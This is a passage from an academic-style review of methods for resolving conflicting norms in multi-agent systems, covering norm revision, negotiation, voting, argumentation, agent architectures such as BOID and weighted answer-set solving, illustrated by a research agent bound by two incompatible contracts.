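A fast method for finding norms would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. The same paper proves that finding an ideal obligation is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a limited change to an existing prohibition would make it ideal. Drivers may accept a small change to a familiar rule more readily than a new rule, so the second result matters for any scheme that promises the smallest possible revision.

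The 2022 method, called DDNR, gives up the search for an ideal norm and looks for a better one. It can revise a norm in three ways:

- Weakening makes the norm forbid less, for example by raising the speed limit or ending it sooner.
- Strengthening makes it forbid more, for example by lowering the limit or extending it to trucks.
- Alteration allows changes in both directions at once.

The program generates candidate changes from the traces. If the limit is 40 km/h and some offenders drove at 41, 44 and 50, it tries those speeds as new limits. It considers only a bounded number of combinations, which keeps the running time polynomial but means that it can miss the best norm. It selects the candidate with the highest accuracy, which is the share of journeys that are either positive and comply with the norm or negative and violate it.

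Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a ten-kilometre stretch of motorway with cars and trucks. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm and the rest ignored it. A journey was positive if the vehicle's CO₂ emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and the trip took less than 450 seconds, which means averaging more than 80 km/h. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 1,500 vehicles each, every one with a randomly chosen speed norm. On average, the original norms classified 54% of journeys correctly. The revised norms did better, as long as the program chose among the candidates by accuracy:

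| Revision | Candidate picked at random | Most accurate candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 52% | 56% |
| Strengthening | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration | 51% | 78% |

Weakening achieved little because most of the original norms were already too weak. Only about 7% of journeys violated them, although 47.5% were negative. Most of the benefit comes from the final selection. A randomly chosen strengthening wrongly outlawed a further 25% of all journeys, compared with 3% for the most accurate one.

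These figures need some caution because a random speed limit is easy to improve on, and a limit set by a traffic engineer would probably have started well above 54%. The figures also measure how well each revised norm sorts journeys made under the old one, but drivers will behave differently once the limit changes. In the simulations, some strict limits caused traffic jams because obedient drivers slowed down and held up everyone behind them. A revised norm can sort old traces accurately and still make later journeys worse, so the system has to collect new traces after each revision and check again.

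Revising several norms raises a problem closer to conflict. Dell'Anna and colleagues construct a case with two norms and four journeys, in which the program weakens one norm and strengthens the other. The revision increases the number of correct classifications from three to four out of eight. But each journey now complies with one norm and violates the other, so the number of journeys that both norms classify correctly falls from one to none. The program can avoid this by scoring the norms as a set. Since the number of combinations grows quickly, it scores a random sample of them.

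DDNR does not check whether its revised norms conflict with each other. The traffic example does not need this check because all its norms prohibit driving too fast or too close, and a driver can comply with all of them by slowing down. If the norms also included obligations, such as keeping to a bus timetable, a stricter speed limit could create a new conflict, so a designer would have to test for conflicts after every revision.

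### Revising norms and sanctions while the system runs

Several researchers have built systems that revise their norms while running. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervisor that monitors the agents, compares their behaviour with the current norms and the system's objectives, and decides whether to change a norm and how. IRON, a program by Morales and colleagues, creates norms when the agents' behaviour leads to undesirable states. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews this work, describes IRON's norms as conflict-free and notes that IRON also aims to avoid over-regulation.

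The same review covers three methods that extend the idea. Riad and Golpayegani's system creates norms at run time for systems whose objectives may conflict. It decides which norms to adopt by drawing on similar past cases and using a utility function that combines the system's objectives with those of the agents. This function must determine how much each objective counts, as a curtailment policy does for a pair of norms. Another method generates norms with variables, so that one norm can cover many agents or objects, and a third lets the agents themselves request new norms.

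A designer can also keep a norm's wording and change the penalty for breaking it. In *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) use a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, to learn from a running system how obeying or violating each norm affects the objectives. Their program combines what it learns with an estimate of the agents' preferences to choose new sanctions, and it quickly found the best revisions in a traffic simulator. It needs the estimate because a fine deters only agents who would rather obey than pay, but in an open system the agents' preferences may be unknown. DDNR's designers chose to revise the norms themselves partly to avoid relying on such an estimate.

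Changing the sanctions for conflicting norms, without narrowing either norm, can change which one agents break, but the conflict remains. Hill's bus driver cannot both drive safely and keep to the timetable. If the company fines drivers heavily for lateness and lightly for speeding, they will probably speed. Reversing the fines would lead to safer driving and late buses, but the driver would still break a rule on every trip until somebody rewrote the timetable.

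## Resolving conflicts by agreement when no authority stands above both sides

Ranking norms and rewriting them both require someone with the authority to decide which norm gives way, and nobody has that authority over both the funder and the non-profit.

The two organisations can instead settle the conflict themselves. They know things that a ranking leaves out, such as how much early publication would harm the funder and whether the non-profit could wait a year for the data. They can also agree on terms that neither contract contains, whereas ranking the norms only determines which existing one prevails. And if both accept a change, neither can later object that a program rewrote its contract.

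Boella and van der Torre (2006), in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, present negotiation as an alternative to three other sources of norms. Critics doubt that designers can write all the norms of an open system in advance. An agent that acts as legislator is vulnerable to attack and fraud. Conventions can emerge without a designer, but they form slowly and are hard to change. Negotiation avoids these problems but needs a fair and efficient procedure, which is difficult to design.

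### Changing the terms

In their 2006 paper on renegotiation, Kollingbaum and colleagues start from NoA's consistency labels. When an obligation is inconsistent, the parties have to open up at least one way of fulfilling it that breaks no other norm. They can make three kinds of change:

| Change | With toy blocks | For the research agent | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the obligation | "Move a from r" becomes "move any block" | Users may publish a summary instead of the data | The non-profit |
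| Narrow the prohibition | "Do not move a" becomes "do not move a from s" | The ban covers only data that identify patients | The funder |
| Add a permission that overrides the prohibition | The agent may move a from r to u | The agent may claim the commercial firm's fee | The funder |

Widening an obligation adds options that do not conflict, whereas curtailing it removes the options that do. The permission is the smallest of the three changes because the ban stays in the contract and applies in full again once the permission expires. A permission to move block a from r to u allows one of the two ways to meet the original obligation, which makes the obligation weakly consistent. A permission to move a from r to anywhere would make it strongly consistent.

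The labels show the negotiators which changes would work, but not which to choose or what the other side might want in return. The funder could free the agent to deliver its report either by lifting its ban on publishing, which would mean giving up secrecy, or by paying the commercial firm's fee.

In *Contract Formation through Preemptive Normative Conflict Resolution*, Vasconcelos and Norman (2009) look for conflicts before agents sign a contract. The agents write the contract as rules, each of which creates norms when certain conditions hold. A program checks whether the rules could produce conflicting norms and suggests amendments that narrow them. Suppose one clause bans publication of any data the project produces, and another requires publication of any data that a user submits for analysis. The norms conflict only if a user submits project data, but the program can work out from the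 conditions that this might happen. It could then suggest limiting the second clause to data from outside the project.

Checking for conflicts before signing helps, because a party that dislikes an amendment can still refuse to sign. But the check covers only the clauses being negotiated. The research agent signed the funder's contract before it dealt with the non-profit, so even a perfect check of that contract would have found no duty to publish.

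### A bargain over the data

Suppose the research agent has not yet accepted the non-profit's terms and acts as go-between while the two organisations look for a deal. All the payoffs are invented. The analysis is worth 6 to the funder and −2 to the non-profit. Publishing the data is worth −9 to the funder if done immediately, −3 after one year and −2 after two. For the non-profit, publication is worth 6 immediately, 4 after one year and 3 after two.

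With patient data, let us say that publication at any time would cost the funder 9 in legal claims. Each cell gives the funder's payoff and then the non-profit's:

| Terms | Ordinary data | Patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | −3 and 4 | −3 and 4 |
| Publish after one year | 3 and 2 | −3 and 2 |
| Publish after two years | 4 and 1 | −3 and 1 |
| Never publish | 6 and −2 | 6 and −2 |
| No deal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

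With ordinary data, either delay is better for both sides than no deal. The funder would prefer two years and the non-profit one. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard proposal from game theory, picks the terms with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The product is 3 × 2 = 6 for one year and 4 × 1 = 4 for two, so they should publish after one year.

With patient data, any plan to publish leaves the funder worse off, while the non-profit loses if the results are not published. A fee of 3 for analysis without publication would make the deal worthwhile for both, leaving the funder with 3 and the non-profit with 1. But if the non-profit's statutes forbid it to charge, no amendment would make the deal better for both sides than walking away. The agent should then turn down the service and tell the funder that it cannot deliver the report.

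The agent can walk away only because it has not accepted the terms. If it had accepted them, failed talks would leave both contracts in force, and the non-profit could refuse any delay and insist on the publication it was promised. An agent that expects to renegotiate should do it before signing.

Bluffing can also ruin a deal. If the funder claims that publication after one year would cost it 7 rather than 3, that option appears to leave it with −1, and the non-profit may settle for two years. But if the non-profit also bluffs, claiming that data released after two years would be worth only 1 to it, no terms look acceptable to both, and the talks fail even though two of the options would have benefited everyone. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a worthwhile trade is possible but not certain, no voluntary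 procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

Even if both sides are honest, the result depends on their bargaining power. A non-profit that can credibly say "one year or nothing" will get one year, since the funder prefers 3 to 0. If the funder can make the final offer instead, it will get two years. In practice, a free service with thousands of users has little reason to discuss its terms with any one of them, so the agent may never get to propose an amendment.

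Nobody is bargaining for the patients. The funder refuses to publish their data only because it expects legal claims. If the patients could not sue, the figures for ordinary data would apply to theirs too, and both organisations would agree to publish the patients' data after a year.

### From desires to norms with sanctions

Boella and van der Torre describe how a group of agents can negotiate new norms, through what they call the social delegation cycle:

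1. The agents, or their representatives, combine what individuals want into a goal for the group.
2. They negotiate a norm to achieve the goal. It consists of obligations for each agent, along with sanctions or rewards.
3. Each agent decides whether to accept the norm.

In a small version of their main example, three agents must share five tasks. Agent 1 can do tasks 1 to 3, agent 2 can do tasks 2 to 4, and agent 3 can do tasks 3 to 5. Each wants the tasks it cannot do to get done, and would rather not do any itself. They adopt the goal of completing all five. Agent 1 proposes that it do task 1, agent 2 do task 2, and agent 3 do the rest. Agent 2 accepts but agent 3 refuses. Agent 2 then offers to do task 3 as well, and the others accept. The norm includes sanctions, because otherwise each agent might leave its share to the others.

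The agents make proposals in a fixed order, and a proposal succeeds only if all agents accept it. On its turn, an agent may break off the talks instead of making a proposal. Nobody may repeat a proposal, so talks about a finite set of options must end, though not necessarily in agreement. In a related model of how a group shares out an existing obligation, Boella and van der Torre add a penalty for the agent who breaks off. The penalty discourages deadlock, but somebody has to impose it, and the funder and the non-profit have nobody to do so.

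Boella and van der Torre limit which goals can be proposed, using conditions borrowed from research on merging inconsistent information. Under one of these conditions, fairness, a merger of two agents' desires may not give full preference to either agent. If the funder wants secrecy and the non-profit wants publication, neither can be the group's goal, but getting the data analysed can be.

This protection weakens with more agents. Suppose one agent wants p, another wants q, a third wants r if p holds, and a fourth wants r to be false if q holds. These desires cannot all be met, and the conditions allow a merger that drops the fourth agent's desire. The fairness condition does not prevent this because no two of the desires clash by themselves.

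An agent accepts the resulting norm if the norm satisfies some desire that would otherwise go unmet, and if every other agent does best by complying as long as the rest comply. A rule to drive on the right meets the second condition without sanctions, since nobody wants to drive into oncoming traffic. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a rule to cooperate meets it only if the sanction makes cheating unattractive.

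Boella and van der Torre intend the benefits of an accepted norm to outweigh its disadvantages, but their formal test doesn't compare them. Taken literally, the test would let the funder accept immediate publication because it gets the data analysed, even though the funder ends up with −3. A program should compare the agent's whole position with and without the norm.

The cycle is also better at creating norms than at repairing them. Boella and van der Torre assume that agents can fulfil any new obligation together with the existing ones, so a duty to publish is not an acceptable proposal while the funder's ban stands. (Their formal condition, as printed, checks only the existing rules for consistency. A program should check the old and new rules together.)

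To predict how others will respond, an agent needs to know what they want, and the model assumes that this is common knowledge. In *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games* (Boella, Caire and van der Torre, 2008), the agents instead begin by communicating their goals and powers. An agent can gain by lying at this point. For example, if agent 3 denies that it can do task 4, agent 2 has to do it.

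Agents' abilities also give them power. Only agent 1 can do task 1 and only agent 3 can do task 5, so either can hold up the whole plan, while the others could manage without agent 2. Boella and van der Torre note that being the only agent able to do something can also be a drawback, since the others will expect that agent to do it. They think power matters less here than in contract negotiation, where agents choose their partners, because here the agents set the group's goal on equal terms. But those equal terms don't help anyone who is neither included in the negotiation nor represented by the negotiators.

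### Merging norms by majority

Agents who cannot agree unanimously could vote. Laurence Cholvy and Christophe Garion have developed logics for merging contradictory sources by majority, which keep a statement if more sources support it than support its negation. This method would resolve many conflicts between norms quickly, and on a single yes-or-no question nobody gains by misstating a preference. But the funder and the non-profit would tie at one vote each. A third organisation could break the tie, but whoever chose it would in effect choose the result.

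A vote on several connected norms can even create a conflict. Suppose three laboratories merge their rules, and each starts with a consistent rulebook:

| | Must send data for analysis | Whoever sends data must publish it | Must not publish data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laboratory 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Laboratory 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

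An agent could comply with any one of the three rulebooks but not with the merged one, a problem social choice theorists call the discursive dilemma. The laboratories could avoid it by voting on whole rulebooks, but then each might prefer its own, leaving them deadlocked again.

Majority voting also ignores how much each party has at stake, so a party that stands to lose 9 has the same vote as one that stands to gain 1. If the organisations that want open data create ten subsidiaries, each with a vote, they will outvote the funder every time.

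### Argument among stakeholders

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a program that weighs the stakeholders' reasons instead of taking a majority vote. The program builds arguments from the norms each stakeholder supplies. Some arguments attack others, and the program looks for sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that defend themselves against attacks from outside the set.

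One example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where possession is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

- The parents' norms say that the house should tell them about bad behaviour, and should then leave the police out of it. These norms promote health, responsibility and autonomy.
- The law says that the house should alert the police. This promotes health and legality.
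- The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it to. This promotes customers' good and privacy.
- The teenager argues that smoking for medical reasons does not count as illegal. This argument fails because an observation shows that the smoking is recreational.

Two sets of arguments survive, one containing the law's argument for alerting the police and the other containing the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments against it. To choose between them, the program uses a ranking of the values, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Liao and colleagues offer two principles for comparing sets of values. When all the values are in a single order, the "democratic" principle amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the "elitist" principle to comparing the lowest. The democratic principle favours alerting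 the police, because only the law's set includes legality. The elitist principle produces a tie, because both sets include health.

So the method depends heavily on who ranks the values. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to do this when they approve a product, and suggest that users could choose the ranking if the system can do little harm. This is reasonable for a smart home, but the funder and the non-profit have no authority above them both to set the ranking.

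Stakeholders can manipulate the labels too. If the manufacturer tagged its privacy norm with "legality", citing data-protection law, both sets would contain the top value and the democratic principle would also give a tie. Liao and colleagues point out that a stakeholder who writes its norms after seeing everyone else's also has an advantage.

A later version, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drops the fixed ranking. It compares the stakeholders to autonomous countries in international law, none of which ranks above another. When they disagree, the program tries three methods:

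1. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments together and checks whether the attacks among them already settle the matter.
2. It pools the norms themselves, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could have made alone.
3. If both fail, it applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation.

The second method combines norms from different sets. In an example about a smart speaker, the law requires companies doing business in Norway to comply with the EU's data-protection regulation. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. The duty to comply follows only when the two sets of norms are combined. This gives the program a new argument against another of the manufacturer's norms, which requires the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a serious danger.

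Pooling could also help the research agent. Suppose the non-profit's terms exempt confidential data, and all project data count as confidential under the funder's contract. Together, the two documents imply that the agent need not publish, and neither organisation has to give anything up. But if there is no such exemption, the arguments for publishing and withholding attack each other, and the program has to fall back on its rules of precedence. The funder and the non-profit may not agree on who should write those rules, and ties are possible even with rules in place.

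The design does have two strengths. The program can show the losing side which argument defeated its own, and the stakeholders can inspect one another's norms for bias. It could also give a say to people who have signed nothing, since Liao and colleagues want to include everyone affected, even those who merely share an environment with the system. Patients could therefore be stakeholders in the research agent's decision, but a designer still has to think of including them. The stakeholders also have to anticipate the sensitive situations when they write their norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds that such reasoning often struggles in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear.

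### Deciding whose norms govern

Countries have long dealt with conflicts between their laws without a common superior. Each country, like each US state, has choice-of-law rules that determine when its courts apply another jurisdiction's law. In Hill's example of a lawsuit between spouses over an accident, Virginia's rule required its court to apply Kentucky law, so the court did not have to merge the two laws or decide which was better.

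In *The Modular Logic of Private International Law* (2011), Phan Minh Dung and Giovanni Sartor treat each legal system as a separate module of arguments. They distinguish the question of whose courts may decide a case from the question of whose law those courts should apply. Software agents could use similar rules. For example, the law of the place where a laboratory collected its data might govern the data's publication. Li, Jiang and colleagues, in *Contextualized Institutions in Virtual Organizations*, similarly give each institution a "governance scope" that defines its remit, and use these scopes to find conflicts between institutions that regulate the same agents.

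One advantage over bargaining is that the answer depends on facts such as where an accident happened, which are usually easier to check than what somebody wants. Legislators can also write exceptions to protect outsiders such as patients. But power still matters, because the party that drafts a contract can often choose the governing law in the small print.

Choice-of-law rules can also cause deadlock. If Kentucky's rule had pointed to the law of the couple's home state, and each state had followed the other's choice-of-law rules, Virginia would have referred the case to Kentucky and Kentucky would have sent it back. Lawyers call this renvoi. A system can stop the loop by applying the other side's ordinary law without its choice-of-law rules, but then the result may depend on which court hears the case.

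A choice-of-law rule may also fail to resolve the research agent's conflict. The funder's contract and the non-profit's terms could both be valid under the same country's law, since people can make two promises that they cannot both keep. A court could then order the agent's owner to compensate whichever organisation the agent let down, but the agent would still have to choose which one to let down.

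## Leaving the norms in place and choosing which one to break

An agent can also deal with a conflict by leaving both norms as they are and knowingly breaking one of them. This may be the research agent's only option if neither organisation will change its terms before the report is due. The agent then has to decide which breach is less bad.

The agent's owner can make that decision without authority over the funder or the non-profit, because the decision changes neither contract. The organisation whose contract the agent breaks can still pursue its claim.

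Designers have to make it possible for agents to violate norms. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, distinguish regimentation, which forces an agent to follow its norms, from enforcement, which lets the agent break them but attaches consequences. Regimentation works badly when norms conflict. *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms* points out that a planner that may never violate a norm produces no plan if it cannot resolve the conflict.

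Modgil and Luck, in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, warn that the whole system may perform worse if each agent alone decides whether to comply with norms. Much therefore depends on how the agent makes that decision.

### Types of agent

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) build an agent from four sets of conditional rules, for its beliefs, obligations, intentions (existing commitments) and desires. When rules from different sets conflict, the agent follows the set that comes first in a fixed order, which defines the agent's type.

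Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ordered in 24 ways, but only six put beliefs first. Broersen and colleagues call these six types realistic, since an agent whose desires override its beliefs is thinking wishfully. Social agents put obligations before desires, and selfish agents do the reverse. Stable agents (also called "simple-minded") put existing intentions before both obligations and desires. Santos and colleagues mistakenly reverse this order when they describe the stable type.

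The agent works out its goals as follows:

1. It starts from what it has observed and applies its belief rules until they yield nothing new.
2. It applies one rule from the next set in the order, unless the rule's conclusion contradicts something it has already concluded.
3. It returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, moving to a later set when the earlier ones have nothing to add.

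Suppose the research agent already intends to publish the data but would like to keep them for a second project. Its type then determines the outcome in four cases out of six:

| Order after beliefs | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Stable, social | Publish |
| Intentions, desires, obligations | Stable, selfish | Publish |
| Desires, intentions, obligations | Selfish | Withhold |
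| Desires, obligations, intentions | Selfish | Withhold |
| Obligations, intentions, desires | Social | Not settled |
| Obligations, desires, intentions | Social | Not settled |

The type of norm does not settle the last two cases, because both norms in each are obligations. The designer can rank the norms by numbering the individual rules. Otherwise, the program computes a complete set of conclusions for each way of resolving the conflict and selects one of these sets.

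Working out complete sets takes longer, but it can reveal consequences that a comparison of two norms would miss. Broersen and colleagues take an example from Dignum and others, in which Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he acquires a new duty to warn Bob, which comparing the two promises would not reveal. Even if the task is trivial, people will think Al unreliable if he lets Bob down without a warning.

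A fixed order also gives no reason for the agent's choice. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, consider someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. The original design can give the duty to help a higher priority but leaves the reason implicit. Their extended version connects each duty to its purpose, such as saving a life or keeping a promise, and the agent compares the purposes. Somebody still has to rank the purposes, but people may find it easier to agree on that ranking (a life matters more than a lunch) than on numbers for rules.

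Criado and colleagues let the order of norms vary with the agent's circumstances. Their agent ranks sets of competing norms by how well the norms cohere with one another and with its beliefs and goals. This suits an agent whose roles change, but makes its behaviour harder for others to predict.

### Comparing the two breaches

An agent can also put numbers on the two options. Santos and colleagues describe two designs by dos Santos Neto and colleagues, ANA (2012) and NBDI (2013), that do this when an obligation clashes with a prohibition. The agent compares two sums:

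- the value of keeping the first norm plus the value of breaking the second
- the value of breaking the first norm plus the value of keeping the second

In ANA, the value of keeping a norm is the value of any reward plus a number for the agent's attitude to the state the norm regulates. If the agent wants the state, this number is positive for an obligation to bring it about and the corresponding negative for a prohibition. The value of breaking a norm is the value of the punishment, which is usually negative.

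Suppose the research agent values publication at 2. The other figures are also invented:

| | Duty to publish | Ban on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own attitude | 2 | −2 |
| Reward for keeping the norm | 3 (more free analysis) | 5 (last part of the grant) |
| Value of keeping the norm | 5 | 3 |
| Value of breaking the norm | −4 (no more free analysis) | −9 (repaying some of the grant) |

Publishing scores 5 − 9 = −4 and withholding scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the agent withholds the data.

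The rule counts the agent's own wishes twice, once in favour of publishing and once against withholding, but a designer should count them only once. If the agent valued publication at 5, publishing would score −1 and withholding −4, so the agent would publish. If the 5 counted only when the data were published, withholding would no longer lose 5 points and would score −4 + 5 = 1, so the agent would withhold the data.

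NBDI uses the same comparison but ignores the agent's dislike of a state, so an unwelcome duty scores no worse than one the agent is indifferent to. Both designs base the scores on the agent's own goals and desires. If the agent has no goal concerning patients' privacy, the calculation leaves out harm to patients, however serious.

### Several conflicts at once

When an agent has many norms, settling conflicts pair by pair may break more norms than necessary, because the conflicts can affect one another. *An Argumentation Inspired Heuristic for Resolving Normative Conflict* (Oren, Luck and colleagues, 2008) represents all the norms and their conflicts as a graph. Each norm is a node, and an edge joins two norms that the agent cannot both follow.

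In their example, Alice has promised to go to the theatre with Bob and to visit her sick mother in hospital. She must also cook dinner for friends and write a paper for her boss, though a superior permits her to delay the paper. The graph has five edges:

- theatre and hospital
- hospital and paper
- paper and cooking
- cooking and theatre
- paper and the permission to delay it

The conflicts among the four obligations form a square, and the permission conflicts only with the paper. Alice can keep two obligations at opposite corners, either theatre and paper or hospital and cooking. The permission is compatible with the second pair, so the largest conflict-free set is hospital, cooking and the permission.

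The permission breaks the tie even though Alice does not have to use it. This is reasonable here, because with permission to delay the paper she lets down only Bob. In general, though, a method that counts permissions alongside obligations could favour a set that breaks more obligations.

Alice can also use her preferences. She ranks Bob above her friends, and her boss above her mother and her friends. She prefers permissions to obligations. Each preference turns an edge into an arrow from the stronger norm to the weaker. She has not ranked Bob against her mother, so arrows run both ways between theatre and hospital.

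Oren and colleagues compare three ways to select norms from the resulting graph:

- Random dropping picks an arrow at random, drops the norm it points to, and repeats until no arrows remain.
- The second method selects the largest conflict-free set.
- The third selects the largest preferred extension. This is a set of norms that, like the sets of arguments in the smart-home example, contains no conflicts and answers every outside attack with one of its own. It also cannot be enlarged without losing these properties.

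The set of hospital, cooking and permission passes the third test. The theatre attacks both hospital and cooking, but the hospital attacks it back. The paper also attacks both, but the permission attacks the paper. The pair of theatre and paper fails because neither norm attacks the permission back. Without the permission, Alice would instead go to the theatre and write the paper, leaving her mother without a visit, because she ranks her boss above her mother.

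Random dropping does much worse. If each of the six arrows is equally likely to be picked, random dropping finds the three-norm set in only one run out of nine. In about one run out of ten, the paper obligation eliminates the other obligations before the permission eliminates it. Alice is then left with only the permission and does none of the four things she was supposed to do.

Oren and colleagues tested the methods on random graphs of 16 norms, averaging ten runs for each number of conflicts. All three methods kept fewer norms as conflicts increased. The largest conflict-free set keeps the most norms by definition, and preferred extensions kept more than random dropping. The methods gave similar results when there were very few or very many conflicts. The test measured how many norms each method kept, but not how important those norms were.

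Preferred extensions handle loops of odd length badly. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, no norm can defend itself, and the method drops all three even though the agent could follow one. Loops of even length are less of a problem. In the circle of four norms that NoA's ranking rules could not resolve, the two permissions form one preferred extension and the two bans form another, so the agent at least has two consistent options.

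The graph adds nothing to the research agent's original problem, which has two nodes and one edge. Without a preference, the agent can only choose at random. The model also assumes that an agent that ignores a norm once will always ignore it. If the research agent ignored the funder's ban for one dataset, it would ignore the ban for all the others.

### Colouring the graph

Finding the largest conflict-free set can take impractically long when there are many norms. Joyce's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2020, posted online in 2025), uses a quicker approximation. The program colours the graph so that no two conflicting norms share a colour, scores each colour, and keeps the norms with the best-scoring colour.

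Alice's graph needs only two colours, one for theatre and paper and the other for hospital, cooking and the permission. If the score is the number of norms, the second colour wins. Joyce also allows scores based on priorities, which count how often a norm of one colour beats a norm of another. On that basis the first colour wins by three to one, and Alice goes to the theatre. The designer's choice of score therefore decides what happens to her mother. (Joyce's score for *lex posterior*, as printed, counts a win for the older norm, which is the reverse of the maxim.)

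A colouring with the fewest colours may miss the largest set of compatible norms. Joyce gives a graph of six norms whose best colouring has three colours with two norms each, although three of the norms are compatible. A variant of the method therefore adds any norm that doesn't conflict with those already chosen. Joyce proves that the chosen sets satisfy the test of self-defence, assuming that every attack is mutual. Any conflict-free set passes the test under that assumption, so the proof does little to show whether the agent has respected its priorities.

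In tests modelled on those of Oren and colleagues, choosing the largest colour class kept about as many norms as choosing the largest conflict-free set, and more than dropping norms at random. Joyce reports that preferred extensions kept the most norms, but this cannot be right if the graphs were the same, because a preferred extension is conflict-free and so cannot be larger than the largest conflict-free set.

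The more useful addition is a version that keeps the losing norms. It works through the colours from best to worst and curtails each new norm where it conflicts with one already accepted. The agent follows the weaker norm whenever the stronger one does not apply or cannot be followed. For example, a duty to work from 9:00 to 17:00 and a duty to take lunch from 12:00 to 13:00 become a duty to work except during lunch.

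This removes the all-or-nothing assumption, so the research agent could publish the dataset it sent for analysis and still keep all the others secret. Unlike the curtailment of Vasconcelos and colleagues, this need not change the contract, because an agent can privately use the curtailed ban to guide its own conduct. Joyce did not test this version, but showed that its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of norms, provided the colouring is no slower.

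### Choosing a plan

The graph methods count norms but don't account for the agent's goals. Shams and colleagues instead compare whole plans, scoring each by the total value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates. Their program counts the violations in each plan, so it can also handle conflicts among three or more norms.

In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Two norms apply:

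- Nobody may build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks. A violation costs 5.
- If poison is detected in the water, the agent must stop distribution for 2 time units. A violation costs 10.

Suppose the water is found to be poisoned, but the hospital cannot open in time if the supply stops. A plan that achieves both goals and keeps the water running scores 25 for the hospital plus 18 for the camp, minus a penalty of 10, which makes 33. A plan that stops the water and organises only the camp scores 18. The agent therefore supplies poisoned water to the hospital. It would stop the water only if the penalty exceeded the hospital's value of 25, so the designer has to set a penalty that reflects the harm the norm prevents.

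Their definition also requires a plan to achieve at least one goal, so the agent can never choose to do nothing. If the hospital were the only goal and the penalty were 30, the agent would carry out a plan that scores −5. A designer could correct this by including an empty plan with a score of 0. The research agent needs an empty plan too, since delivering no report may be better than breaking either contract.

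### Minimising weighted violations

A general-purpose solver can make these comparisons. In answer set programming, a programmer describes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the consistent sets of conclusions, known as answer sets. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) expresses obligations as weak constraints. An answer set may break a weak constraint but incurs a penalty. Each constraint has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, then uses lower levels to choose among the answer sets that remain.

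The method can be applied to Plato's dilemma, in which someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a child to hospital in an emergency. The duty to help the child is at level 3 and the promise at level 2, and a further rule prevents the person from doing both. The solver returns a single answer set, in which the person helps the child.

Weights within a level allow trade-offs. If three compatible obligations together matter as much as a fourth that conflicts with them all, the designer can give the three a weight of 1 each and the fourth a weight of 3. This addresses whether two promises to friends can outweigh one to the boss, a question Oren and colleagues left open.

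The agent may also be unsure which norms apply. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. A norm with weight 1 requires the car to move right to let the vehicle pass, and a norm with weight 2 forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist.

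| | No cyclist | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in position | 1 | 1 |

The car chooses the option with the better worst case, so it stays in position. If there is no cyclist, it has blocked the emergency vehicle unnecessarily. Engesser and Ciabattoni defend this caution because the possibilities need not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to take a simple average, but a car that knows the chance of a cyclist is one in a million should use that knowledge.

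They also show that the decision is best given the facts, as well as the agent's beliefs, if the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are correct. One such norm for the car is "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". Under these conditions, a program can quickly translate the decision into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which solvers already exist.

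### Are weighted obligations just prices?

Adding up violations seems to let a large enough reward outweigh an obligation. In the ANA example, the non-profit could get the research agent to publish by raising its reward from 3 to 7. Publishing would then score 0 and withholding would still score −1, so the agent would publish and breach the funder's contract. Enough small duties could also outweigh a large one. If a dinner promise has a weight of 1 and a child's life has a weight of 1,000, then 1,001 dinner promises would outweigh the child's life.

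Levels prevent this kind of exchange. With the child at level 3 and dinners at level 2, Hatschka and colleagues' solver chooses the child however many dinners are at stake. BOID's fixed order similarly stops a social agent from giving up an obligation to satisfy a desire. But under a strict order, the slightest breach at a higher level outweighs any number of serious breaches below it. It makes sense to reserve separate levels for duties that nobody should trade away and to use weights for the rest, whether a designer sets those weights or the agent learns them from behaviour.

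The levels have to be assigned carefully. Hatschka and colleagues describe a procedure that starts from the designer's statements that one obligation matters more than another. It puts every obligation that outranks no other at the lowest level, sets those aside, and repeats the process with the rest for the next level up. An obligation that the designer forgot to compare with any other therefore ends up at the lowest level, where any obligation at a higher level overrides it.

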